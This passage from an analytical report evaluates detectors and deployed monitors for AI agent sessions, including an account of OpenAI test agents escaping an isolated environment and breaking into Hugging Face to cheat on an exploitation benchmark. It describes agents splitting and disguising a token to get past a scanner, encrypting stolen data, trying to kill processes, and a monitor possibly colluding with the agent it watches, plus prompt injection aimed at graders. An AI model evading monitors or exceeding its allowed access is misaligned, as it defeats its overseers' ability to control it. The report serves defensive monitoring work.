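Zavrak also tried self-supervised learning, in which a network is first trained on benign sessions, without labels, to match two altered copies of the same session. This pretraining didn't reduce the need for labels. With 10% of the labels, the score was 0.686, lower than without pretraining, and with all of them it was 0.939, about the same as without it. The network still needs labelled attacks after pretraining, so this isn't a test of unsupervised detection either.

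Training on attacks can also make a detector label everything as an attack. In *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Del Rosario (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to find attacks whose individual steps look harmless. The training data contained 80,851 examples, including 35,026 artificial agent sessions. Del Rosario estimated that about 90% of the data concerned attacks.

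The model did fairly well on a multiple-choice security test, answering 74% of the questions correctly. Del Rosario then gave it 30 sessions to classify as benign, suspicious or malicious. It labelled 10 of the 15 benign sessions malicious, a false-positive rate of 66.7%, and the other 5 suspicious. It labelled 9 of the 15 attacks (60%) malicious, so its verdicts on this small sample were no better than guesses.

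The model's mistakes were on routine work. One session queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report, and the model classified it as data theft. Another checked disk space, and the model classified it as an attempt to exhaust resources. Del Rosario concludes that the model had learned to associate any series of steps with an attack because its training data contained so few harmless series.

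With only 15 benign sessions, the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 38% to 88%. The obvious quick fix, a longer prompt explaining that most business workflows are harmless and giving examples, produced exactly the same scores. Del Rosario takes this as proof that prompting can't correct biased training, but one prompt and 30 sessions are too little evidence to prove that. The results suggest that a team with labelled attacks should collect at least as many examples of ordinary work.

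### Learning only from normal sessions

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that learns from normal sessions, without attack labels, which tools an agent calls, in what order and under what conditions. It flags sessions that depart from these patterns.

One test agent works for a clinic, where it analyses a patient's symptoms, recommends departments, and fetches a checklist from each. A patient with ankle pain and anxiety might go to orthopaedics and then psychiatry, or the other way round. A detector that memorised whole sequences would need examples of both orders. With 18 departments, there are 4,896 possible sequences of three different departments.

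TraceAegis avoids this by arranging the tools in levels. Tools that always come first, such as the symptom analysis, get the highest level. Tools that can swap places, such as the departments, share a lower level. The program then cuts each session into short sequences that each contain one department, so 18 sequences replace the 4,896.

Next, a language model summarises when each short sequence occurs. If knee pain and arm pain both led to orthopaedics in past sessions, the rule for orthopaedics lists both. The program first checks a new session for short sequences that never occurred before, and then checks whether the familiar ones meet their listed conditions. A session that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department passes the first check but fails the second. A rule like this could catch record 2 if it included who had supplied the new account number.

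Liu and colleagues generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal sessions for each of two agents, the clinic agent and one that handles purchasing at a car maker. Half of the abnormal sessions follow new sequences of calls, and half follow familiar sequences with slightly altered contents. As a baseline, they asked language models to judge the sessions directly. The table gives the clinic results for three models. The false-positive rates are calculated from the reported scores, which imply a test with 300 normal sessions.

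| Language model | Direct: recall | Direct: false-positive rate | TraceAegis: recall | TraceAegis: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78% | 5% | 96% | 3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78% | 2% | 97% | 8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76% | 52% | 93% | 36% |

TraceAegis raised recall with every model, but its false-positive rate depended heavily on the model. With GPT-OSS-120B, it produced almost four times as many false alarms as the direct method. Half of the test set is abnormal, so the higher recall outweighs the false alarms there. If attacks were rare, the direct method's flags would be correct about three times as often as TraceAegis's, and a team with few reviewers might prefer the direct method.

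Without the levels, the F1 score with GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.948 to 0.499, below the 0.865 that the same model achieved with no rules. Whole sessions mixed several departments together, and the summarised rules were muddled and incomplete.

Liu and colleagues also tried the method on a real agent that a technology company uses to look for software vulnerabilities. A team at the company planted 140 abnormal sequences, for example by making the agent write its report before it had verified its findings. TraceAegis detected 132 of them. The researchers don't report how many false alarms it raised, so the trial doesn't show how much work the detector would create.

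All three agents follow a fixed workflow, so a new sequence is suspicious. Office-agent does whatever employees ask, so many of its legitimate sessions would contain a new sequence. Good–Turing estimation can predict roughly how common new sequences would be.

A detector can also learn what is normal from activations, the numbers the agent's model computes internally. Naagarajan and Streif recorded these just before each step. They averaged the activations from successful sessions only, measured how many standard deviations each step was from that average, and scored a session by its most distant step. They tested the method on 660 customer-service sessions, of which only 64 had succeeded.

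| What the score uses | AUROC for failed sessions |
|---|---|
| Activations | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Rare links between steps | 0.619 |
| Text embeddings | 0.551 |
| A language model's judgement | 0.433 |

Counting steps beat every method except reading the model's activations, but it isn't dependable because failed sessions had longer transcripts than successful ones when the agent served an airline's customers and slightly shorter ones when it served a shop's. Companies that use a model through an API usually can't read its activations, and reading them gave an AUROC of only 0.624 on failures with no tool error. The sessions contain failures but no attacks, so they don't test whether sabotage would stand out in the same way.

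### Failures that repeat their own definition

Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) report the highest score in this literature in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*. A silent failure raises no clear error, for example when an agent keeps repeating the same steps or leaves out part of the answer. The researchers ran two systems of cooperating agents, one for stock-market questions and one for research and writing. They reduced each session to 16 features, including the number of steps, the time taken and the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model processes).

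The "98%" that other papers quote from this study is the best detector's accuracy (the share of all sessions it classified correctly) on the stock-market system, where 62% of sessions were anomalous. The paper gives a total of 4,275 sessions, but its class counts add up to 4,725, and its test scores fit the larger number. The false-positive rates below are again calculated from the reported scores.

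| Method | Training data | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | normal and anomalous | 98% | 97% | 0.4% |
| SVDD | normal only | 96% | 96% | 3% |
| Isolation forest | normal only | 89% | 97% | 23% |
| k-means | unlabelled | 85% | 95% | 31% |

SVDD draws a boundary around the normal sessions and flags whatever falls outside. It performed almost as well as XGBoost, which looks encouraging for teams without labelled failures. K-means groups similar sessions and flags the small or sparse groups. It flagged 71% of all sessions, far too many for a method meant to find rare events. The researchers used labelled sessions to tune every method's settings, so none was fully label-free.

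The larger problem is that the detector did well partly because its inputs nearly contain the definition of an anomaly. Pathak and colleagues label a session anomalous if it calls any agent or tool more than once, reports an error, or departs from the path that an expert expected. The detector's features include the total number of steps and the number of distinct steps. A session with a repeated step has more total steps than distinct steps, so subtracting one number from the other finds most repeats. Repeats occur in 1,484 of the 2,921 anomalous sessions.

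Under this definition, session 314 in the invented log would be an anomaly because the agent searched the contacts for "Brandt, Lyon" and then for "Brandt", which most people would call a sensible second try. XGBoost caught 425 anomalies and missed 13, and SVDD missed the same 13. Pathak and colleagues found that these tended to be short sessions that took a wrong path without repeats or errors. Harmful sessions that look like ordinary work would probably resemble the missed anomalies more than the ones XGBoost caught.

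### Finding the faulty step

A reviewer who opens a flagged session of 60 calls still has to find the faulty one. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to identify it. They took correct sessions in five areas, such as mathematics, programming and web navigation, and introduced an error at a chosen step in a copy of each. The error could be a wrong tool call, a pointless loop, or a signal that the task was finished, which the agent then ignored. A language model wrote the rest of the faulty session. Because the researchers had chosen the step, they knew where each error was without labeling anything by hand. The final dataset contained 63,484 sessions, half of them faulty.

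They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on these data. It detected faulty sessions with an average F1 of 82% over the two classes, up from 70% before the training. The difference was much larger for locating the fault, where the trained model named the right step in 54% of cases and no untrained model exceeded 9%. An answer counted as right only if it also quoted roughly the right content, because the researchers had noticed that models could get about 71% of step numbers right without identifying the fault.

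The comparison gives TrajAD an advantage because the untrained models had no examples of the three kinds of fault or of the answer format. A model twice as large with the same training did slightly worse than the small one, which suggests that the examples mattered more than size.

Detectors may also learn a shortcut from this data, which is to notice a change of writer instead of the fault. The normal sessions are unchanged originals, while the faulty ones have endings written by another model. When the researchers left one area out of training and tested on it, the F1 for detection fell from 84% to 83%, and the share of cases in which the faulty step was correctly located fell from 53% to 38%. This test can't rule out the shortcut, because the same process wrote the faulty endings in every area.

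Naagarajan and Streif found an even simpler shortcut in other collections of failed sessions, where always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. They also replayed 596 failures and could confirm a single decisive step in only 66. In most of the others, the agent had given up while success was still possible. A tool that names one step for every failure can therefore send a reviewer to a step where nothing went wrong. TrajAD covers faulty work, not attacks, so nobody knows whether it would find the step at which an agent obeyed a forged email.

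### Rarer attacks and unfamiliar tools

Abbasi and colleagues came closest to testing detectors at a realistic attack rate. They measured each detector's recall and false-positive rate on *AgentDrift*, then recalculated its precision for attack rates from 1% to 10%. A detector that combined tool counts with the ten behavioural measures had an AUROC of 0.879. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every correct one. At the same attack rate on *AgentDrift*, AlignmentCheck, which did well on AgentDojo, would have a precision of 9.6% with Llama 3.3 and its standard alarm rule. Even 2% is 200 times the rate in the earlier example of 2 bad sessions in 20,000.

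Precision also depended on the kind of harmless sessions in the logs. *AgentDrift* includes 1,500 harmless sessions whose content resembles an attack. The combined detector flagged 39% of these and 12% of the ordinary harmless sessions. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they all resembled attacks. Precision would probably be closer to the lower figure at a security company whose agents routinely read about attacks.

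The researchers also tested how the detectors handled new tools. They hid a growing share of the tool names at test time, as if the company had replaced those tools since training. At first, a neural network that reads the order of calls did better than a detector that never used tool names, with an AUROC of 0.936 compared with 0.830. With all the names hidden, the network's AUROC fell to 0.674 and its false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. It was already the worse detector by the time about half of the tool calls involved unknown tools.

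The problem arose because the network had a placeholder for unknown tools but no training session contained one, so the placeholder's effect on the score was arbitrary. The researchers partly fixed this by replacing a random fifth of the tool names with the placeholder during training. The false-positive rate then stayed between 5% and 7%, but the AUROC still fell to 0.794 with all names hidden. A company that connects its agents to new MCP tools every month would want to train its network this way, but would still need to check its alarm threshold after each change.

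The table compares the seven studies.

| Study | Unit scored | Labels needed | Content needed | Source of anomalies | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zavrak | session | benign and attacked | yes, for good results | altered arguments and tool responses | AUROC 0.64 with metadata, up to 0.975 with text |
| *TraceAegis* | session, cut into short sequences | normal only | yes | generated or planted by researchers | 96% recall and 3% false positives with the best model at the clinic |
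| *TrajAD* | session and step | normal and faulty | yes | faults inserted into correct sessions | F1 of 82%; right step in 54% |
| Pathak and colleagues | session | both, or normal only | little | ordinary failures, labelled mainly by rule | 98% accuracy with both, 96% with normal only |
| Del Rosario | session | examples of attacks and harmless work | yes | artificial attacks | 67% false positives, from 15 benign sessions |
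| Naagarajan and Streif | session | successful only | no, but model activations | ordinary failures with simulated customers | AUROC 0.787 |
| Abbasi and colleagues | session | both; none for AlignmentCheck | depends on the detector | artificial and recorded hijacks | AUROC of 0.879, but 7.6% precision at a 2% attack rate |

None of the seven experiments used a company's ordinary agent logs with only the harm that occurred naturally. The vulnerability agent in the *TraceAegis* trial was in real use, but staff had planted the anomalies. Abbasi and colleagues searched the literature up to September 2026 and found eleven evaluations of comparable detectors. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and no study varied that share. There is no known test on ordinary company logs published since mid-2026, though one may exist.

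A company that stages its own attacks should use the same model, tools and tasks as in its everyday sessions, and hide the attacks among several thousand of those sessions. A detector then can't find the attacks just by recognising the model or the task, and the everyday sessions give a false-positive rate precise enough to plan a reviewer's weekly workload.

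## Reports from deployed monitors

Companies that monitor agents in daily use have large numbers of ordinary sessions, which the experiments lack, but they seldom know whether a given session was bad. So they can publish how many sessions their systems flag, and sometimes how many flags a person confirmed, but hardly ever how many bad sessions they missed. Most of these companies also sell the monitor they are reporting on.

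### A cheap pass, then a language model

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, in private preview as of September 2026, has a typical design. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, statistical and small machine-learning models first scan the traffic for unusual sessions. A language model then judges those sessions and writes a plain-language explanation of each verdict. A third layer examines individual tool calls and their parameters in cases that need a closer look.

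Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* describes an example in which a user asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time. The agent calls its list_inventory tool repeatedly, starting further down the list each time, until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call fails or breaks an explicit policy. The first layer flags the session for its many repetitive calls. The language model classifies the pattern as scraping, the bulk copying of data, and reports "resource exhaustion" with critical severity and a probability of 95%. Its recommendations include limiting or blocking the tool for this user.

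That verdict could be right or wrong, depending on who made the request. A competitor might want to copy the catalogue, but a warehouse manager preparing a stock count would produce the same calls. The 95% is useful for ranking only if about 95 of every 100 such findings are real, and Google's overview gives no figures on this.

The example also suits the design, because scraping can be detected statistically. The theft in record 2 of the invented log took only one email read and one supplier update. A first layer that looks for unusual volume would miss it, so the language model would never read that session. Help Net Security reports that Google is working on letting customers describe their own anomalies in plain language and test the resulting detectors on past traffic. A company that knows about supplier fraud could then write a rule for it.

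Unlike a call counter, a language model reads text that an attacker may have written to manipulate it. In *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*, Levine, Lejeail and Mooney describe how Datadog, which sells monitoring software, monitors its own agents. They point out that a stored conversation may contain text telling the agent that grades it to ignore its grading rules and approve an unsafe response. They consider such graders less exposed than customer-facing agents because a grader can't call tools. But an attacker trying to get past a monitor may only need it to wrongly classify something as harmless.

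Google's analysis runs separately from the live agent, so it causes no delay but can't stop the call it is analysing. An application can fetch the findings and block later calls. This might limit the damage if an agent is halfway through corrupting a catalogue, but it can't retrieve a customer file that the agent has already emailed.

### Why the cheap pass comes first

The first layer exists mainly to save money. Nicolas Grislain, a scientist at Datadog, estimates that scoring every security-relevant event at a large enterprise with a leading language model could cost tens of millions of dollars a day. Datadog is therefore testing a small model called Mambark with a few customers. It learns to predict the next event in a log and scores each event by its surprisal. It passes about 10,000 of 10 billion daily events to an AI agent for investigation. Grislain estimates that each stage costs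 tens of dollars a day.

Grislain's cost figures for the second stage are inconsistent. Grislain also calls it roughly four orders of magnitude cheaper than applying an agent to everything, but a drop from tens of millions of dollars to tens of dollars is six orders of magnitude. At tens of dollars a day, each of the 10,000 investigations would cost less than a cent, which is very little for an agent that looks up several sources. If the saving is four orders of magnitude, the second stage costs thousands of dollars a day. Either figure is far below the cost of applying an agent to everything.

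It is less clear whether the 10,000 events include the attacks. Grislain's performance figures come from public benchmarks, including HDFS and BGL, which have the weaknesses described earlier. Mambark has an AUROC of 0.987 on the Los Alamos login records. With that AUROC, about 130 million harmless events in a log of 10 billion would rank above an attack event on average, and the agent investigates only 10,000.

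Datadog's estimate covers security events from a whole enterprise, but a company's agent sessions may be few enough to read in full. Suppose the company with 20,000 sessions a day averages 20,000 tokens per session, and a language model costs $2 per million tokens read. Reading every session once would cost $800 a day, plus the cost of the model's answers. At that price, a company might reasonably skip the cheap pass and have the model read every session, so that it doesn't lose the ones the cheap pass would miss.

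### Snowflake's reviewed flags

Snowflake, a data-platform company, uses a two-stage system called Dangerous Agent Activity Detection on its staff's agents and plans to offer it to customers. A small model screens the sessions, and a stronger one assesses those it flags, using extra context such as what the user is authorised to do. Snowflake has reported results in two posts, but the figures measure different things.

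Snowflake's post on validating the detector covers 610 flagged sessions that the company reviewed.

| Verdict | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| Needs more context | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

The detector's precision is 3.4%, or 8% if every open case is confirmed. Snowflake warns that this isn't production accuracy, because the detector selected the sessions, the reviewers used a conservative standard, and 26 cases remain open. The 21 confirmed cases include blocked attempts, so not all of them caused harm.

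The explanation for the 561 cases may be the most useful result. Security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting use many of the same steps as an attack, and Snowflake found that neither those steps nor the model's confidence could substitute for context. A team therefore can't expect to fix its queue by sorting flags by confidence. It needs to know who owns the task, what the user requested and what the user was allowed to do, and many agent logs lack this information.

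The same post mentions 98.2% accuracy with faster models. If fewer than 1.8% of sessions are bad, a program that never flags anything would be more accurate.

Snowflake's product announcement reports two other trials. In one, the system analysed about 6,000 sessions over three weeks from staff who test security by staging attacks. It initially found risky activity by all of them, but raised no alerts once it took their authorised scope into account. This is strong evidence that context removes false alarms, but weaker evidence that the system still detects real misuse. A dishonest tester could pass off misuse as authorised work, and the announcement doesn't mention any planted attack that went beyond the authorised scope.

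In the other trial, about 12,000 sessions from engineering staff served as a supposedly harmless comparison group. The system flagged three people. Two were doing development work that looked like network enumeration (listing the computers on a network), a common early step in a break-in. The third flag caught a real incident, in which an agent had terminated a process for all users of a cloud workspace. Counting every flag in the comparison group as false would have misclassified this incident.

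One correct flag in three can't be reliably compared with 21 in 610, because with only three cases, the 95% confidence interval for precision runs from about 1% to 91%. The announcement also counts flagged people, while the validation post counts flagged sessions, so a person with 50 suspicious sessions would count once in the announcement and up to 50 times in the validation post.

Snowflake also looked for misses, which few operators report doing. Three language models independently read every session, including those the system had classified as harmless, and people reviewed the cases where the models disagreed. The announcement doesn't give the number of misses found. People would not have reviewed a session that all three models misjudged in the same way, and the earlier data from Mohl and colleagues suggest that models share mistakes.

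The system processes about 18,000 sessions a day and flags less than 0.2% of them. That is fewer than 36 sessions, which one or two people could read. If 3.4% of the flagged sessions were real cases, reviewers would find about one a day, but it is unclear from the posts whether the daily flags come from the same version and stage of the system as the 610.

### OpenAI's expanding coverage

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for its internal coding agents in which GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its strongest model, read whole sessions, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls. The monitor initially had no lightweight first pass to filter sessions. Over five months, it covered tens of millions of sessions. It raised moderate-severity alerts on about 1,000 of them, at most 1 in 20,000, and no alerts of the highest severity.

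Finding no cases of the worst behaviour in 20 million sessions would put its rate below about 1 in 7 million by the 3/n rule, but only if the monitor recognises every case. As evidence that it does, OpenAI reported that the monitor had flagged everything employees had reported on their own. Employees mostly notice obvious misbehaviour, so this test is easy to pass. The monitor may also be the same model as the agent it watches, in which case it could share the agent's blind spots or, worse, deliberately leave its misbehaviour unflagged.

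OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) explains why a monitor should follow the whole sequence of actions. An agent tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem, but a scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, which works like a password. The agent then split the token into two fragments, disguised them, and joined them while the program was running, so that the token never appeared in one piece. Each step could look acceptable on its own, but the agent stated openly in its comments and reasoning that it was trying to get around the scanner.

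OpenAI paused internal use of this model and built a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user, who can resume it after a false alarm. To test the new safeguards, the company replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only low-severity cases, but it gives no counts. In one missed case, the agent's commands were hanging, so it tried to kill every process it was permitted to kill on that machine. The command timed out and the outcome was minor, but a risk ranking meant to prevent harm should score the attempt, since the same command might work next time.

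Unmonitored work was a larger problem. The March figures applied only to coding traffic. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that the monitors had concentrated on internal deployments and the most advanced training runs and had not covered every run that used tools. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that the July intrusion into Hugging Face began in internal evaluations where the monitors were not active. If a monitor catches 95% of the bad sessions it reads but reads only 60% of all sessions, and bad sessions are spread evenly, its overall recall is 57%. If bad sessions are concentrated in the other 40%, recall could be zero.

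Other operators have similar gaps in their agent inventories. Google's product lists only agents that meet its technical requirements, such as running on Google's platform. Levine and colleagues found that some of Datadog's agents contacted model providers directly, so an inventory based on the company's gateway would have missed them.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that had four layers by October. Small classifiers called activation probes look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity, and OpenAI accepts false alarms at this layer to miss as little as possible. A language model then reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent can read the full history and run code in an isolated environment. For sensitive work, according to Diario TI, a further automated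 investigation compares the session with network logs and other data before alerting a person. This comparison can reveal actions missing from the agent's own log.

The October design also allows an estimate of how much the probes miss. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that a random 5% of the activity that passes the probes also goes to the language model, so each bad session found in this sample represents about 20. Suppose the probes lead to 90 confirmed cases in a month and the random sample contains one. The probes then missed an estimated 20 cases, and their recall is 90 out of 110, or 82%. An estimate based on one case is very rough, and it leaves out any session that the language model also misjudges. Internal coding traffic and the most advanced training runs still skip the probes and go straight to the language model.

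OpenAI tested the new system on a replay of the Hugging Face incident. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their restricted environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face in the real incident. OpenAI had expanded the system because of this incident, so success on the replay is only weak evidence of how well it would detect unfamiliar ones. Diario TI adds that nobody has published an independent validation.

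A live case from September is better evidence because nobody had staged it. A model reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. However, this is a single case that OpenAI chose to report. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, outside testers Rein and Kaufman (2026) report several new vulnerabilities in the system as it stood on and before 21 July.

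In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored, with large differences between workloads. False alarms can also interrupt work. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, which could mean stopping a training run.

### Flag rates that measure different things

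Codenotary, which sells a monitor called AgentMon, announced in June 2026 that it was watching more than 3 million agent interactions a day for its customers and that about 7% of these interactions, or roughly 210,000 a day, triggered an anomaly detection. This rate is hardly comparable with Snowflake's figure of less than 0.2%, so the difference is not evidence that Codenotary's customers have worse-behaved agents.

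Codenotary's definition of an anomaly is much wider. It includes leaked passwords and attempts to act outside approved limits, but also excessive token use, abnormal retries and violations of internal policy. The restart without a ticket in record 4 would presumably count, although it harmed no one. In its announcement, Codenotary calls the 210,000 events "potentially unsafe or non-compliant" but doesn't say how many anyone confirmed. Checking them all at two minutes each would take about 875 full-time reviewers. Techzine repeated the figures but relied on Codenotary's data, so its article doesn't independently confirm them. *Codenotary launches AgentMon 3 for AI agent security* (Salivio, 2026) reports that the volume had grown to more than 5 million interactions a day by July, again by the company's own count.

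Codenotary doesn't define an interaction, so the share of sessions with at least one flag is unclear. If an interaction is a single tool call and a session has 20 calls, that share could be 77% if the flags are independent, or only 7% if they all fall in the same sessions.

At Salesforce, 1.8 million prompts a day led to fewer than 30 alerts, a rate at the other extreme. Matt Rittinghouse and Millie Huang of Salesforce presented these figures at a security conference in March 2026, and Handelman (2026), in *[un]prompted 2026* confirms the talk's speakers and title. The details below come from *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, third-party notes based on the talk's transcript.

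Salesforce's customers build their own agents, more than 12,000 of which are active each day. Salesforce's monitor compares each session with the past behaviour of the user, the agent and the customer's organisation. It measures how often the agent queries the database, what share of the data it retrieves, and how rarely agents access the fields it reads. The team also tried scoring the complexity of database queries, expecting data thieves to write more complex ones. They dropped this score because the agents write the queries, so complexity mostly reflected the agent's design.

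Fewer than 30 alerts per 1.8 million prompts is less than 1 alert per 60,000 prompts, but up to 1 per 400 active agents. The notes also describe adjusting the detection logic to produce a desired number of alerts. Any anomaly detector can be set to raise 30 alerts a day, so the figure measures the analysts' workload, not the amount of abuse. The talk doesn't report precision because Salesforce was still building a process to record whether alerts were correct.

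| Operator | What it counts | Volume | Flagged | Share | What a flag means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codenotary | interactions | over 3 million a day | about 210,000 | 7% | a security, compliance or operational anomaly |
| Snowflake | sessions | about 18,000 a day | at most 36 | under 0.2% | possible dangerous activity |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | sessions | tens of millions in five months | about 1,000 | at most 0.005% | an alert of moderate severity |
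| Salesforce | prompts | about 1.8 million a day | under 30 | under 0.002% | an unusual session for analysts to investigate |
| Datadog | security events | about 10 billion a day | about 10,000 | 0.0001% | an event for an AI agent to investigate |

Ranking these operators by flag rate doesn't show whose agents are safest or whose monitor is best. Datadog has the lowest rate but sends far more cases to its second stage than Salesforce sends to its analysts. A useful comparison would also need each operator's precision and an estimate of how many cases it misses. Snowflake comes closest to providing these. It reports reviewed flags and a second reading of unflagged sessions, but no count of misses.

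### The privacy cost of logged content

A language model needs to read a session to judge it, so Google's system requires customers to log prompts and responses, which OpenTelemetry leaves out by default. Google's scanners also need permission to read those logs. Levine and colleagues found email addresses and other personal information in both the prompts and the outputs of Datadog's own agents, so logs kept to detect data theft also need to be protected from theft.

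Salesforce monitors records of what the agents did and avoids reading prompts, because the prompts belong to its customers. These records can reveal an agent that suddenly downloads a whole customer table, but not the theft in record 2, which can be detected only from the content. Detection currently takes 12 to 24 hours because the system runs in batches.

*When AI Agents Go Rogue* (Machine Learning Week, 2026), the abstract of a talk about detecting risky agents such as those on Salesforce's platform, lists more than 30 features of agent behaviour. The inputs include scores from filters that check prompts for planted instructions and toxic language, so the detector does not need to store the prompts themselves. But such a filter would probably score the forged email in record 1 as harmless, because it reads like an ordinary business letter.

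Another option is redaction, which removes sensitive details before the monitor reads the session. Snowflake removes access keys and user identities. If a final scan still finds sensitive data, the system marks the session as failed and withholds all of it from the monitor. This protects privacy, but an agent that is collecting passwords may well produce the sessions that fail. Snowflake keeps failed sessions visible and doesn't count them as harmless, so someone has to deal with them before the company can claim to have covered every session.

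Redaction weakens detection less when the replacement text preserves the links between records. If a program blanks out the account number in both record 1 and record 2, the monitor can no longer tell that the new number came from the email. If the program replaces the number with "account A" in both places, the monitor can still make that connection. It can't check whether account A belongs to Halden Ltd, but it can report that an outsider supplied the number.

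Snowflake's aliases apply only within a session. This makes it harder to follow one person through the logs, but it also hides patterns across sessions. If a thief sent three employees the same account number and a program gave it a new alias each time, the three sessions would look unrelated. A permanent alias would connect them, but it would also let anyone with access to the log piece together an employee's working day. Snowflake keeps the real identities separately for authorised reviewers, who can look for such connections once something looks suspicious.

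Keeping the type of the removed information also helps. One of Datadog's detections looks for a prompt that seems to request stolen data, followed by sensitive tool output in the same session. Levine and colleagues limited it to credentials and certain kinds of personal data because ordinary email addresses appear in so much routine work. Applying that limit to redacted logs requires a label such as "access key" in place of the removed text, rather than a row of asterisks. Even with the type preserved, the detection doesn't prove that any data left the company, so a reviewer needs a later record that shows where it went.

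Redaction programs that search for known patterns can also miss secrets. When the OpenAI agent split its token to get past a scanner, a redaction program would probably have missed the two halves too, and anyone who read the log could have joined them.

Privacy rules can also determine who checks an alert. Snowflake describes a recent OpenAI service, Private Safety Processing, which runs automated safety reviews without requiring OpenAI to retain customers' content. No outside person reads the sessions. Customers investigate the alerts themselves and decide what to share, so OpenAI can't calculate the alerts' precision unless customers report which ones were real.

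## Incident reports: what logs revealed and how late

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Both companies later published much of what their logs contained. We can use these accounts to work out how long an unstaged intrusion by agents ran before anyone recognised it, which we can't learn from experiments or flag rates.

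The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of finding and exploiting software weaknesses, and were supposed to work without internet access. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), they reached the internet through flaws in an internal server that supplied software packages, then looked for the test's solutions on Hugging Face. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seem connected to ExploitGym and a related test.

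### A weekend at Hugging Face

At 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, one of Hugging Face's production machines returned its configuration to the agents, including passwords and access keys. At 16:07 the agents ran their first command on a production machine. Less than 13 hours later they had administrator access to several groups of machines.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits language models with the detection. The company's anomaly detection uses them to separate real signals from the daily noise in its security records, and several signals together pointed to the intrusion. The disclosure gives no time for the first signal but places the detection "earlier this week", which suggests Monday the 13th, since 16 July was a Thursday. Hugging Face published a longer timeline on 27 July. A summary of it by the IT company noze, *Hugging Face publishes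 the technical timeline of the intrusion*, puts the agents' last action at 14:14 UTC that Monday, after the security team had cut their network access. If Monday is right, Hugging Face recognised the intrusion between 43 and 58 hours after the first theft.

The disclosure credits the correlation of signals. Drawing on the later timeline, noze reports that several security tools raised signals during the attack, but nothing connected them or raised their severity in time. Both accounts can be true if the signals were correlated only at the end. By then it was too late to protect the data, because the agents had copied a private dataset related to the test to OpenAI's systems by 17:28 on Sunday.

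Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes, "any day of the week". The wording suggests that weekend staffing was part of the problem. If so, a better anomaly score alone would have helped little, because the highest-ranked alerts would still have waited for someone to read them.

### Reading the log afterwards

Hugging Face gave the log of the attack to language-model agents, which rebuilt the order of events, listed the credentials the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. The final reconstruction groups about 17,600 actions into roughly 6,280 clusters.

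Hugging Face first tried commercial models that run on their providers' computers, but the providers' safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands. Noze identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). Running it on its own machines also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company.

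The same thing could happen in an everyday monitor that uses a language model as its second stage. The provider is most likely to block sessions full of attack commands, and a program that treats a missing verdict as "nothing found" would drop those sessions from the queue. Putting blocked sessions near the top would be safer.

The agents had split, encrypted and compressed much of what they sent. According to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets that investigators found after reproducing the agents' encryption key. A detector that relies on the meaning of text would have had little readable text to analyze, although long strings of random-looking characters can be suspicious in themselves.

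The reconstruction also draws on records that Hugging Face's live detector didn't have. Many came from another company's sandbox (an isolated computing environment), which the agents had taken over as a base. Hugging Face's security team retrieved those logs while stopping the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an interactive replay, includes 17,613 actions, of which 4,914 date from 9 and 10 July, before the first theft from Hugging Face's production machines. The speed of the reconstruction is therefore good evidence that language models can help investigators, but weak evidence that they can catch an attack in progress.

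The two companies' records don't fully agree either. According to noze's report of Hugging Face's timeline, the agents were running commands with full privileges in the outside sandbox from 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI's first confirmed case is at 11:34, more than seven hours later. OpenAI may have lacked the earlier records.

A count of actions would probably not have revealed the attack. Investigators recovered 7,677 actions from 11 July, the busiest day, or about 5 a minute. Office-agent makes about as many calls in a working minute, and a large hosting site handles far more traffic. The count could stand out only when compared with the history of a single machine or account.

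### Telling an agent from a person

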